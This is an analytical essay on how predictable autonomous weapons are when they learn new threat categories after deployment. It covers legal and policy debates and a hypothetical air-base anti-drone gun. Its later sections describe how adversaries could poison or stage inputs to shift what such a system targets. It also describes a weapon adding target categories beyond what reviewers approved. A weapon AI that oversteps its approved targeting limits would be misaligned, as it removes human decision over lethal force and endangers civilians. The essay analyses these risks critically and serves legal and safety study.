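# Predictability of autonomous targeting systems that learn new threat categories after deployment

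## What these systems are and what it means to predict them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some proposed systems would also keep learning after deployment, so what they treat as a threat would depend partly on what they encountered in the field. Much of that experience would come from opponents, civilians and chance events. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether anyone could predict such a weapon's behavior well enough to use it. They disagree partly because "autonomous", "learning", "threat" and "predictable" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

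### Autonomy without learning

The definition above is close to the one in US Defense Department policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar one, as does the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), what counts is the sequence after a person switches the weapon on. Sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon fires when the readings match a target profile, which is a general description of a type of target. By that test landmines are autonomous weapons, and so are close-in weapon systems, the radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The best known of these guns, the US Navy's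 Phalanx, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. (Many states in the GGE leave mines out. Sari does too, on the ground that a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and makes no choice between candidates.)

Field learning is a separate property, meaning learning that continues after deployment and changes the system's own decisions. Engineers also call it "online" or "in situ" learning. The weapon's decision rule can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the current sensor readings and θ is the parameters, the stored numbers that determine how readings become decisions. In a frozen system, θ stays the same after deployment unless people install an update. In a system with field learning, a further rule changes θ based on the readings the weapon has collected, so the same x can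 produce no shot on Monday and a shot on Friday. A frozen system may still respond to its surroundings in complicated ways. For example, a radar that follows a missile revises its estimate of the missile's position many times a second, but this isn't learning because θ does not change.

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes a related distinction. It defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals and intelligence as its ability to work out the best way of achieving them. A drone that is free to search a wide area for hours, but attacks by one fixed matching rule, has a good deal of autonomy and little intelligence.

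Some definitions of autonomous weapons mention learning. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that changes its own internal states and "may also be endowed with some abilities for changing its own transition rules". Transition rules are, roughly, what θ encodes. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object that a definition of this kind decides the legal argument in advance. They argue that nobody could test a weapon that rewrites its own rules as thoroughly as the law demands, so every autonomous weapon would be unlawful by definition. That is a good reason to treat learning as optional, but the objection is slightly unfair to Taddeo and Blanchard. Their word "may" already makes learning optional, and even the missile-tracking radar changes its internal states. Separating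 autonomy from learning also matters in practice, because the four decades of experience with Phalanx involve autonomy and tell us little about field learning.

### What is in service

The well-documented autonomous weapons work from categories that people set beforehand. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on), compares radar emissions with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. Sari considers it typical for the operator to pick the category and the weapon to find its members. According to Sari, a widespread working assumption is that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets, and no existing system automates the whole of target selection.

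People who dispute this picture most often cite Libya in March 2020, where, according to a UN panel of experts, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drones developed and validated targets on board. The account also does not show that the drones learned, since a frozen system can find a target without a link to its operator.

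Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, judged in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the use of machine learning in weapons was still experimental because it made their behaviour harder to predict. They also reported that humans set in advance which categories of target loitering weapons could attack. These findings may be out of date after nine years, as the ICRC now lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends. The ICRC also warns about weapons whose functioning can change after activation through machine learning, but it does not link this hazard to any named weapon in service.

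It is not publicly known whether any fielded lethal system adds threat categories by itself. Armed forces and manufacturers have obvious reasons to keep secret the technical details that would settle the question: whether a weapon's parameters can change in use, who checks a change before it takes effect, and how often a signature library gets new entries and from what data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that neither policymakers nor machine-learning researchers have clearly distinguished conventional autonomous weapons from AI-powered ones. The label "AI-enabled" is little help, because a weapon sold under it may carry a network whose training ended at the factory. Learning could also happen on a server that sends the weapon new signatures, and this still counts as field learning if no person approves them.

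### An imagined base defence

Suppose an air base a few kilometres from a town is guarded by a system of radars, cameras, radio receivers and a gun that shoots down small drones without human approval. A threat category is a class of objects or behaviour that a system treats as something to attack. This system starts with one, "hostile small drone", which the developers trained on recordings of a handful of known drone models. The base commander sets the mission parameters, which are the limits that people place on a system's use. In this case, the system may attack only small airborne objects, inside a fixed perimeter, for a certain number of hours.

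This system is much like the gun on the ship, except that it may learn new drone types from what its sensors record. This appeals to armed forces because an enemy with an unfamiliar drone will not wait for the developers to collect recordings and send an update. But hobby drones, a farmer's crop-sprayer, a courier firm's delivery craft and many birds also fly near the base. The civilian activity nearby makes this example different from current practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene.

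Over a month of use, the system could change in three ways that have very different consequences.

A system could get better at recognizing a category that stays the same. For example, the developers' recordings might include a certain quadcopter that the system at first misses in fog, but misses less often after several foggy nights. The targets it attacks then more closely match what people meant by "hostile small drone."

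The boundary of the category could shift. Suppose the drones that attacked the base all carried grenades slung underneath, and the system learns to give a high threat score to any slow multi-rotor craft with something hanging from it. The category now includes the crop-sprayer, even though nobody added a new category or changed the label in the software. The boundary can also contract, in which case the gun doesn't fire when it should.

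The system could also create a new category. It might group together recordings that fit none of its known types, perhaps of small gliders that emit no radio signal, and begin to attack members of the group. No one would have considered whether this gun should shoot at gliders. In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, the alliance's political council defines which sets of targets may enter the targeting process, and development, legal validation and prioritisation follow before anyone fires. A weapon that created a category by itself would take over the council's decision.

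In the notation above, the threat category is the set of readings x whose threat score exceeds some threshold. In both an improvement and a boundary shift, θ changes and some readings cross the threshold. People can tell the two apart only by checking the change against what they intended the category to contain. This makes it hard to permit improvements while forbidding shifts, because the parameters alone do not show which has occurred. A new category is easier to spot if the software keeps an explicit list of classes. If it produces only a single score for "attack", even a new category looks like another movement of the boundary.

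Outside events can cause any of these changes. An opponent might use data poisoning, deliberately supplying inputs to change what the system learns. The courier firm might switch to a new model of aircraft, which is an example of drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in what those inputs mean. Drift also affects frozen systems, but they do not adjust to it. If the system labels every object it shoots down as a confirmed threat, it creates a feedback loop, in which its own actions produce the data it next learns from.

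### A threat is not yet a lawful target

A threat category is a statistical class, defined by how closely sensor readings resemble one another. The class that matters in law is the military objective, which depends on facts about the war. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

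Some objects, such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles, meet these conditions by nature, and a description of their shape and signal is a fairly good proxy for the legal class. Others meet them only temporarily. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary use. The bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers and a protected object afterwards, but it may look the same to a sensor throughout. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, but the GGE's latest draft no longer includes this restriction.

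A purpose-built attack drone is military by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter, like the bus, becomes a military objective only through how someone uses it. The base-defence system therefore faces a harder problem than the ship's gun, which fires at incoming missiles, which are almost certainly military. Better recognition would not solve this problem, because a classifier that detected every multi-rotor craft with a load underneath would also flag every crop-spraying drone that fits that description. Similarly, evidence that the system has learned to detect gliders reliably does not establish that attacking them is lawful.

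Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, apply to every attack. Distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers who are surrendering or wounded are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, so the ICRC concludes that the user must assess, when activating the weapon, every strike that might follow. Sari disagrees about the timing and holds that the duty to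 verify continues until the weapon has identified a particular object.

Before using a new weapon, parties to the same protocol must also carry out a weapons review under Article 36, which checks whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A weapon needs a new review if a modification alters what it does, and in the ICRC's view this includes changes that machine learning makes to how the weapon selects or engages targets.

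### Predicting behaviour and predicting effects

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2020) asks what it means to call an intelligent system predictable. The study starts from the demand that AI should do what people expect of it (predictability), and for intelligible reasons (understandability). For a weapon, predictability has two senses. Predictability of behaviour is how well one can foresee what the system will do with a certain input, and predictability of effects is how well one can foresee the harm and damage its use will cause in a real setting.

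A weapon's behaviour can be predictable when its effects are not, and vice versa. A landmine's behaviour is about as predictable as a weapon's can be, since it explodes under enough pressure, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. The reverse could be true of the base-defence system if it were on a barge in an empty stretch of sea, with a short-range gun and no civilian traffic for a hundred kilometres. Its learning might make it quite uncertain which drones it would fire at, but one could say with some confidence that it would not harm civilians. At the air base, even if the gun fired exactly when its developers expected, it would be uncertain where the wreckage would land. Lundgren and Wood mention debris over inhabited areas as one way in which weapons that aim only at objects can kill people.

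Forecasting a system's effects requires a forecast of its behaviour and of what will come within range and what will be nearby. With a frozen system, these tasks are separate. Testers can feed it inputs and record what it does before working out which inputs it will meet in the field. If the system learns in the field, the tasks are linked, because its parameters on day thirty depend on everything its sensors recorded over the previous twenty-nine days. Testers cannot fully predict its response to an input without specifying that history, so forecasting its behaviour also requires a forecast of its surroundings.

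Spazian and colleagues argue that a machine's predictability can change, because it depends on the environment and on how well the people concerned understand the system. Suppose two identical copies of the base-defence system spend a month at different bases, one near a farming town and one on a coast full of gulls. A commander who then moves from one base to the other may wrongly predict what the gun will shoot at, even though it is the same model.

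## Three views on whether such systems can be predicted well enough to use

Lawyers, philosophers, governments and defence researchers have made arguments that support three views of targeting systems that learn after deployment. Suppose a commander misjudges how a gun will behave because it has spent the past month learning among gulls. On the first view, armed forces should not field such a gun at all. On the second, they could field it if its developers had restricted what it could learn. On the third, a gun unable to learn would have been worse, because the enemy's drones have changed over the same month.

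### The case for prohibition

The most direct legal argument against field learning in weapons comes from Lundgren and Wood, who make it in passing while criticizing other people's definitions. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A weapon with field learning can change the rule by which it selects targets after its last test.
2. What it learns depends on what it encounters, so nobody can work out in advance every rule it might adopt.
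3. The state that fields it therefore cannot make sure, as a weapons review under Article 36 should, that international law would not prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
4. The same uncertainty means that users may be unable to direct the weapon at a specific military objective or to limit its effects. Article 51 of the same protocol treats attacks with such weapons as indiscriminate and forbids them.
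5. Deploying the weapon is therefore illegal.

Lundgren and Wood call such a deployment "fundamentally illegal". Later in the same draft, they say only that self-changing systems "likely would be illegal to use" and are worth banning in advance for that reason. The weaker version is fairer to test, because they also say they do not mean to settle which weapons are permissible. The stronger version is also too broad, since it seems to apply to any weapon that can change its own internal states, which would make a ship's gun illegal because of its radar. The argument makes sense only for weapons that change θ.

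Step 3 is also open to challenge. Article 36 does not require a state to rule out every unlawful use of a weapon before approving it. Even rifles could not meet that requirement.

The ICRC puts more weight on step 4. In its view, a lawful weapon must be capable of complying with the law in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. If a weapon's design prevents its users from understanding, predicting or explaining what it does, then using it is "tantamount to blind firing". Learning makes this worse, because the weapon may apply force in circumstances, and in a manner, that its user did not foresee. The ICRC also considers whether statistics could help. Writing about swarms, whose members can produce behaviour together that nobody designed, it says that forecasts would have to be probability distributions tied to the inputs people anticipate. It finds it hard to accept that a commander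 could reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects on that basis, and concludes that such machine-learning weapons would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature. (The summary of the same paper has "potentially".)

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its proposed prohibition depends on whether people can sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. The prohibition doesn't mention learning, so a weapon that learns in the field could in principle remain legal under it. This position is narrower than Lundgren and Wood's.

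A 2016 essay on OxPol, a University of Oxford politics blog, argues that learning machines are unpredictable. Its proof is Gaak, a two-foot robot from a 2002 experiment with learning robots at a science centre in South Yorkshire. Left unsupervised for fifteen minutes, Gaak found a gap in a barrier, crossed a car park and reached the M1 motorway, where a motorist almost hit it. This is weak proof, since a robot with a fixed rule for following walls and going through gaps could have done the same. The essay argues more convincingly that testers cannot properly verify a system that keeps changing, and that nobody knows how fast or in which direction it would change in an unconstrained environment. It adds that an adversary could exploit a system's constant need for new sensor data by feeding it fake data.

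The strongest objection to this case is that people can sometimes limit a weapon's effects without knowing how it will behave. A base-defence gun on a barge in an empty sea might learn almost anything and still harm no civilians. Step 4 seems to fail for this gun, at least with regard to effects, even though the gun learns in the field.

A critic can reply that this exception is real but small. The ICRC accepts that commanders can assess possible strikes in advance if they strictly limit the weapon and where it operates. But armed forces want weapons that learn for use in unfamiliar and changeable places, few of which resemble an empty sea. The ICRC also points out that hacking, spoofing and deception make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. This reply is persuasive for the air base near the town, but a critic who makes it concedes that the legal problem comes from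 learning in a particular setting and that learning alone does not make a weapon illegal.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes a moral problem with learning machines that critics of learning weapons can also use. Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise. An operating manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and it burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns in use, however, can behave differently from what any manual describes.

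Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. No command from the operator on Earth caused the accident, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that the programmer of such a machine gives the environment some control over it. In war, the environment includes the enemy, so if the gun at the air base shoots down a crop-sprayer because last week's attackers flew craft with grenades slung underneath, those attackers have gained some control over the gun.

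A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors in order to improve. Even a proof that its overall performance will reach an optimum does not rule out mistakes along the way. Matthias argues that statistics do not settle who is responsible either, since knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors. This affects what "well enough" means for a weapon. An army might know fairly accurately how often its gun will hit a civilian drone without knowing which drone or when. The same is true of a gun that stops learning before deployment, but its testers can at least examine the rule it will use.

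One answer is that somebody chose to switch the machine on. Some philosophers argue that too many people are responsible for harm caused by AI, not too few. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without warning of the dangers, but treats this as a separate point. With weapons it is close to the main point, because a commander who activates a gun knowing that its choice of targets is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk.

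This answer closes much of the gap, but it also weakens the comparison between the gun and a soldier. Armies use soldiers even though they too learn in the field, sometimes learn the wrong lesson, and surprise their commanders. But a court can try a soldier who shoots a farmer, whereas if the gun shoots him, the court can try only the people responsible for it, perhaps for a risk they took weeks earlier. Armed forces therefore have a reason to demand more predictability from the gun than from the soldier.

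Matthias regards giving up learning machines as unrealistic for society, and holds that some tasks are too complex and changeable for any machine with a fixed program. The paper therefore gives some support to both advocates and critics of field learning.

### China's "evolution" criterion

China's official description of the weapons it objects to includes learning, but its proposal would prohibit very little. In a 2018 position paper quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, the absence of human control during the entire task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution". Evolution means the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect.

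China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) now uses the same five features to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. China suggests that states consider a legal instrument to prohibit weapons with all five. Because a weapon must have every feature to be prohibited, the gun at the air base falls outside the prohibition if it has an off switch, however much it learns.

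Under China's definition, learning counts as evolution only if it expands the device's capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations", so learning that stays within expectations would be acceptable. China does not say whose expectations count or how to measure them, although it encourages states to work out more specific criteria. The same paper lists better adaptation to complex and dynamic environments among the purposes of autonomy.

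Other statements from China support the same reading. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), China told campaigners that year that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. China's November 2025 working paper does not mention evolution, though it is a general statement that sets no criteria for any weapons. Judging by these papers, China is closer to those who would permit learning within limits than to Lundgren and Wood.

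### The case for bounded learning

Some specialists in weapons law think that a state could lawfully field a learning weapon if people restricted its learning tightly enough. They distinguish between optimising the means to a fixed goal and acquiring new behaviour. A gun that learns to aim further ahead of fast drones is doing what its reviewers approved, only better. A gun that learns to fire when civilians are closer than its reviewers assumed has acquired new behaviour, even if it now hits more drones. The argument can be set out like this:

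1. People set the weapon's goal, and field learning changes only how the weapon pursues it.
2. People can also set limits on learning that the weapon cannot override.
3. If no change within those limits can raise the risk of unlawful behaviour, the original legal review remains valid while the weapon learns.
4. Any change that would raise the risk, or create a new kind of risk, needs a new review.
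5. Reviewers therefore need to foresee the limits of the weapon's behaviour, but not everything it will learn.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had a similar ambition. Its Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme aimed to develop systems that improve with experience while "constrained within a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override". Its example was a driverless car that becomes safer as it drives.

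The system's threat category on any given day is a set of sensor readings that depends on its parameters that day. Testers cannot forecast this set directly without also forecasting what the system will record before then. Under bounded learning, people choose a larger set in advance, and some mechanism outside the learned part of the software keeps the threat category inside it every day. If reviewers would accept the gun firing at anything in the larger set, they can approve the system without knowing what its parameters will be.

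Defenders of this position doubt that reviewers could assess a learning weapon in a single check before deployment unless its limits were very tight, and many favour repeated reviews during use.

A serious difficulty is that engineers have to define the limit B by things sensors can measure, such as size, speed, position and time of day, and these often do not settle whether an object is a lawful target. A limit such as "small airborne objects inside the perimeter" keeps the gun from firing at lorries, but the system can still learn to treat any object within that limit as a threat, including a crop-sprayer.

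Defenders can reply that reviewers should assume the worst. If nothing civilian can enter the perimeter between midnight and four in the morning, it does not matter much what the gun has learned about crop-sprayers, provided that it fires only during those hours. This reasoning is sound, but it restricts the gun more at some sites than at others. On the barge, B could be very large. At the air base, B might have to exclude most of the airspace for most of the day, and a gun with so little freedom would benefit little from learning.

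### Can learning a new threat category count as optimisation?

The distinction between optimisation and new behaviour is clear enough for aiming, but for threat categories it depends on how people describe the goal. Suppose the goal of the gun at the air base is "protect the base". Learning to attack gliders is then a means to that goal, and so is learning to attack almost anything else that flies. If the goal is "locate and shoot targets", the system could add gliders to its targets and still be pursuing the same goal. Learning to attack gliders goes beyond the goal only if the goal names the category, as in "shoot down hostile small drones of these types".

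Requiring that learning not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour is a better test, because it doesn't depend on how the goal is described. Before the system learned to attack gliders, a civilian glider was in danger only if the system mistook it for something else. Afterwards, the gun may fire at a civilian glider that the system has correctly recognized as a glider, which is a new kind of risk even if most gliders near the base belong to the enemy.

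Under the rule in step 4, a new kind of risk requires a new review whatever happens to the total risk. A review would be required even if the system had also learned that month to spare crop-sprayers, and this saved more civilian aircraft than the new category endangered. The rule seems right, because whether people near the base should bear a new danger in exchange for relief from an old one is a judgement about precautions, and the software has no authority to make it.

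Some kinds of learning do pass the test, although they can look like the creation of a category:

- The system might learn a category of things to spare. If it discovers that craft flying slowly back and forth over a field are usually spraying crops, it can hold its fire. This lowers the risk to civilians. An enemy could exploit it by making attack drones fly like crop-sprayers, but the cost of that mistake would fall mainly on the base.
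- It might divide up a category that people have already approved. If reviewers have accepted that the gun may attack any uncrewed aircraft in a closed zone, the system could separate gliders from quadcopters in order to track each more accurately. The glider class is then new to the software but not to the reviewers.
- It might get better at recognizing an approved drone in fog, provided that it does not do so simply by lowering its threshold, which could make it fire at more civilian drones too.

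Learning a new threat category can count as optimisation only if people have already decided that the gun may attack everything in it. Even then, the approval can go out of date if the category includes objects whose legal status depends on their current use, such as shop-bought quadcopters.

Any other new threat category is new behaviour. If defenders of bounded learning apply their own distinction strictly, they should agree with the critics that a weapon must not add such a category and act on it without a new human decision. The two sides would still disagree about improvements within approved categories, such as better aiming or recognition.

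### The case for adaptation

Advocates of adaptation start from the weaknesses of frozen systems. Their argument, applied to weapons, would be:

1. People train a frozen system on situations they have recorded or imagined, and no training set can cover every possible future.
2. Outside those situations, the system may malfunction.
3. Unforeseen situations are common in war, partly because opponents change their equipment and tactics on purpose.
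4. Taking a system out of service to retrain it is slow, and until that is done it will repeat the same mistakes.
5. A system that cannot learn in use may therefore be more dangerous than one that can.

Most of these steps come from DARPA's descriptions of L2M. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) describes the machine-learning systems of the time as "fixed after training, leaving them unable to react to new, unforeseen circumstances" in the field. Retraining them offline was "a long and arduous process". A slide credited to Siegelmann, who managed the programme at DARPA, makes the first point: "No way to prepare a training set for all possible futures". Slides from DARPA (2018) add that the situation may change after fielding for internal as well as external reasons, so a system may drift away from its training conditions even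 if its surroundings stay the same.

DARPA writes on its page about the programme that systems that can do only what people have trained them to do are "inherently subject to safety hazards" in other situations. The agency considers this limitation especially serious for defence, where situations can be unpredictable and quick adaptation is a top priority.

These statements are about machine learning in general. L2M was not a weapons programme, and DARPA's interest in robots and vehicles that adapt does not show that it wanted guns that choose new kinds of target. DARPA also wanted the learning to respect safety limits and to avoid erasing what a system had already learned. The final step of the argument, which applies it to weapons, therefore goes further than these documents do.

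According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on the US position, American delegates to the GGE regularly argue that fixed standards of human control could reduce effectiveness against adversaries who face no such constraints, and that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the mission. The commentary suggests that a counter-drone system under heavy threat may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition in a city. That would favour autonomy for the gun at the air base. It doesn't show that the gun should learn, because the GGE dispute is about human control, and a gun that doesn't learn in the field can also fire without approval. US policy also requires rigorous verification, realistic testing and legal review, which critics say field learning makes impossible.

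The argument for adaptation also omits the option of updating a frozen system. The base could send its recordings of an unfamiliar drone to the developers, who would retrain the system, test it and return it with human approval. Steps 1 to 4 support faster updates at least as well as they support field learning. If neither version of the gun is reliable enough, the armed forces can require a person to approve each shot.

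Supporters of field learning reply that checked updates arrive too slowly. An opponent who finds a drone that the frozen gun misses can use it every night until the update arrives. If the enemy changes its drones every few days and a checked update takes months, the frozen gun will usually be out of date. The strength of this reply depends on how often the enemy changes its drones and how long a checked update takes, and DARPA's description of retraining as long and arduous is from 2019. Fast learning also makes deception harder to catch. Learning is useful because the enemy keeps changing its drones, but the enemy also supplies much of the data that the gun learns from. If the gun learns overnight, people have only that night to notice that someone has been misleading it.

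Even if the reply succeeds, it supports only the claim that a learning gun is less dangerous than one that stops learning at deployment. The learning gun could still be too unpredictable to use lawfully beside a town. Advocates who accept strict limits on learning, as DARPA did, largely agree with the defenders of bounded learning. They still disagree about how much adaptation to give up for predictability.

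### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which evidence could help to answer.

- How far can outsiders move the threat category? If a few cheap decoys can teach the gun to attack crop-sprayers, the case for adaptation is weakest in the places where enemies are most active. If it would take thousands of consistent encounters, the critics have overstated the danger.
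- Can tests before deployment cover states that the system will reach only later? Lundgren and Wood's argument depends on the answer being no. Defenders of bounded learning can accept that answer as long as tests can cover the limits.
- Do the limits hold while the system learns? The argument for bounded learning assumes that they do, and that engineers can express them in terms that a sensor can measure.
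- Does a frozen system stay reliable as its surroundings change? Advocates of adaptation need it to deteriorate faster than people can check and install updates. Slow deterioration would remove much of the reason to accept field learning in a weapon.
- How much foresight does the law require? If a commander must assess every possible strike in advance, as the ICRC holds, few learning weapons would be usable near civilians. A standard that accepted well-measured error rates would allow more of them.

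## How outside inputs shape what the system learns to call a threat

How much outsiders can change a threat category depends on how the system turns sensor readings into parameter changes. In a full learning cycle, the system detects an unfamiliar object, groups it with similar ones, labels the group a threat, updates its parameters, acts, and records the result.

Engineers have already built much of this cycle for identifying drones, though not as part of a weapon. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that recognizes drones by their radio signals, detects new types and adds them to its list. A Swedish project called Self-Learning Drone Surveillance partly funded the work. The program does not assess whether a drone is dangerous, so it shows roughly how much of the cycle software can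 do from signals alone.

### Noticing and grouping

An ordinary classifier has to assign every input to one of the classes it trained on. If a new kind of drone appears, the classifier labels it as one of those classes, often with high confidence. Open-set recognition lets the classifier reject the input as unknown instead. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that identifies targets in radar images, treats it as inevitable that deployed models will encounter categories missing from their training data.

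Liu and colleagues' program uses distance to separate known types of drone from unknown ones. It converts each signal into a list of numbers, z, so that signals from the same type of drone end up close together. Every known type k has a centre μ_k and an acceptance distance τ_k. The program sets τ_k at the average distance of that type's examples from their centre plus three standard deviations, which covers nearly all of them if the distances follow a normal distribution. It labels a signal with the type whose centre is nearest if the signal falls within that type's acceptance distance, and otherwise stores it as unknown. The researchers trained the program on 18 types of drone and held back six more, and the program rejected signals from those six instead of labelling them as known types.

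Almost anyone near the air base can affect this step. The enemy chooses what to fly, the courier firm buys new aircraft, and a hobbyist installs a firmware update that changes how a familiar drone transmits. Weather, terrain and a friendly unit's new jammer can also distort a signal enough to push it past the acceptance distance, so the system may classify a familiar object as unfamiliar because of the conditions.

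Once the store of unknowns is large enough, the program sorts it into clusters. It tries different numbers of clusters, scores each arrangement mainly on how compact and well separated the clusters are, and discards clusters that are too small, too large or too mixed. The clusters matched the six hidden drone types fairly well, but one type made up most of two clusters, apparently because it emits different signals when hovering, recording and navigating. Another type was also split between two clusters. This fault is mild in a surveillance program, but a gun with the same fault could form a separate category for a familiar quadcopter when it hovers, and that category could then get its own threat label.

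The test for mixed clusters is harder to apply in the field. Engineers usually measure a cluster's purity as the share of its members that belong to its most common true type. Researchers can calculate this from a labelled dataset, but a gun at an air base has no such labels.

The people who fly most often have the most influence on how the system groups its recordings. A courier firm flying identical aircraft on a fixed route will produce a tight cluster of hundreds of recordings, but a few improvised attack drones, each built differently, may not form a cluster at all. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* describes a related problem in radar datasets, where common targets greatly outnumber rare ones and bias the boundaries between classes in their favour.

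### Attaching the meaning "threat"

Liu and colleagues' program can report a new type of drone from a cluster of signals, but the cluster does not show whether the drone is hostile, because a shop-bought quadcopter transmits in much the same way whoever is flying it.

Civilian research on learning new kinds of object often relies on a person to label them. In the usual formulation, which *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) applies to overhead images, the model marks some objects as unknown and sends them to an "oracle". The oracle labels the new classes of interest, so it decides both what the objects are and which of them matter. The model then updates itself, and the cycle repeats.

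Some researchers have tried to reduce the need for an oracle by using pseudo-labels, which are labels that software assigns to its own training data. According to *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026), an early method called ORE finds the parts of an image that look most like an object of some kind and labels them "unknown". The same paper warns that if people have labelled only some of the known objects in the training images, the unlabelled ones make it harder to distinguish known objects from unknown ones. Gaps in labelling therefore also damage the earlier step of recognising an object as unknown. *ADAM* (2025) goes further and uses large language models to infer a name for a new object from its context. That may work well when nobody has manipulated the context, but in a war the enemy arranges part of it.

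A weapon that adds threat categories by itself has no authoritative source to check them against, since a person who confirmed each category would be the one adding it. Its software has to infer hostility from proxies, which are measurable things that tend to accompany an attack.

| Proxy | Why it suggests a threat | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Location near the perimeter | Attackers have to approach the base | A new courier route, or wind pushing a hobby drone off course |
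| Slow circling or a sudden dive | Scouts circle and attack drones dive | Crop-spraying, photography, birds of prey |
| Radio silence | Some attack drones fly without a link | Gliders, birds, a civilian drone that has lost its connection |
| Presence around the time of an attack | Scouts and attackers arrive together | Anyone who usually flies at that hour |
| Shots from allied troops | The troops may have recognized an enemy | A nervous sentry, or a warning shot |

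These proxies are useful, but most of the labels they produce can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. Suppose the enemy attacks the base ten times in a month, with three drones each time, and a dozen harmless craft are within range around the time of each attack. If the system labels everything present as a threat, it collects 150 examples, of which 120 are wrong. If it also requires slow flight, and all the attackers and a quarter of the harmless craft fly slowly, 60 examples remain and half are still wrong. At a base with no civilian traffic, the same rules would produce almost no wrong labels.

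Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a weapon tasked with reducing the enemy's presence, as measured by the sound of gunfire. It ends up attacking building sites and fireworks because they are also loud. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack. Both cases are hypothetical, so they show how a proxy can fail but not how often it would.

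In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), people directed the drone to the gas station, and investigators believe its visual-recognition software then picked out propane tanks. Even if the software recognized the tanks correctly, their appearance could not show that they were a military objective. There is no evidence that this drone learned in the field, but a system that did would also train on its own selection of the tanks as a target.

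The threat label is the weakest point in the learning cycle. Engineers can check afterwards whether an object really was new to the system and whether a cluster contains one type of drone or two. But whether the object was hostile often depends on its operator's intent, which no sensor records. Opponents can stage the best available clues to that intent, and civilians can produce them by accident. The system then uses the inferred label as fact in later steps.

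### Updating, acting and recording

Liu and colleagues' program learns a new type by training on up to 60 examples of it, together with a small stored sample of each old type. The stored examples guard against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new. The program then recalculates the centres and acceptance distances, so adding a type can also change the boundaries of the old ones. If the gun at the air base learned about gliders this way, its treatment of quadcopters might also change, even though quadcopters were behaving as before.

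Developers have more control over updating than over any other step, because they choose the update rule, the size of the memory and the number of examples, but they do not choose the examples themselves. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people from the US Defense Department's office for digital technology and AI, describes learning over time as "functionally, internal drift", meaning that the system changes as well as its surroundings.

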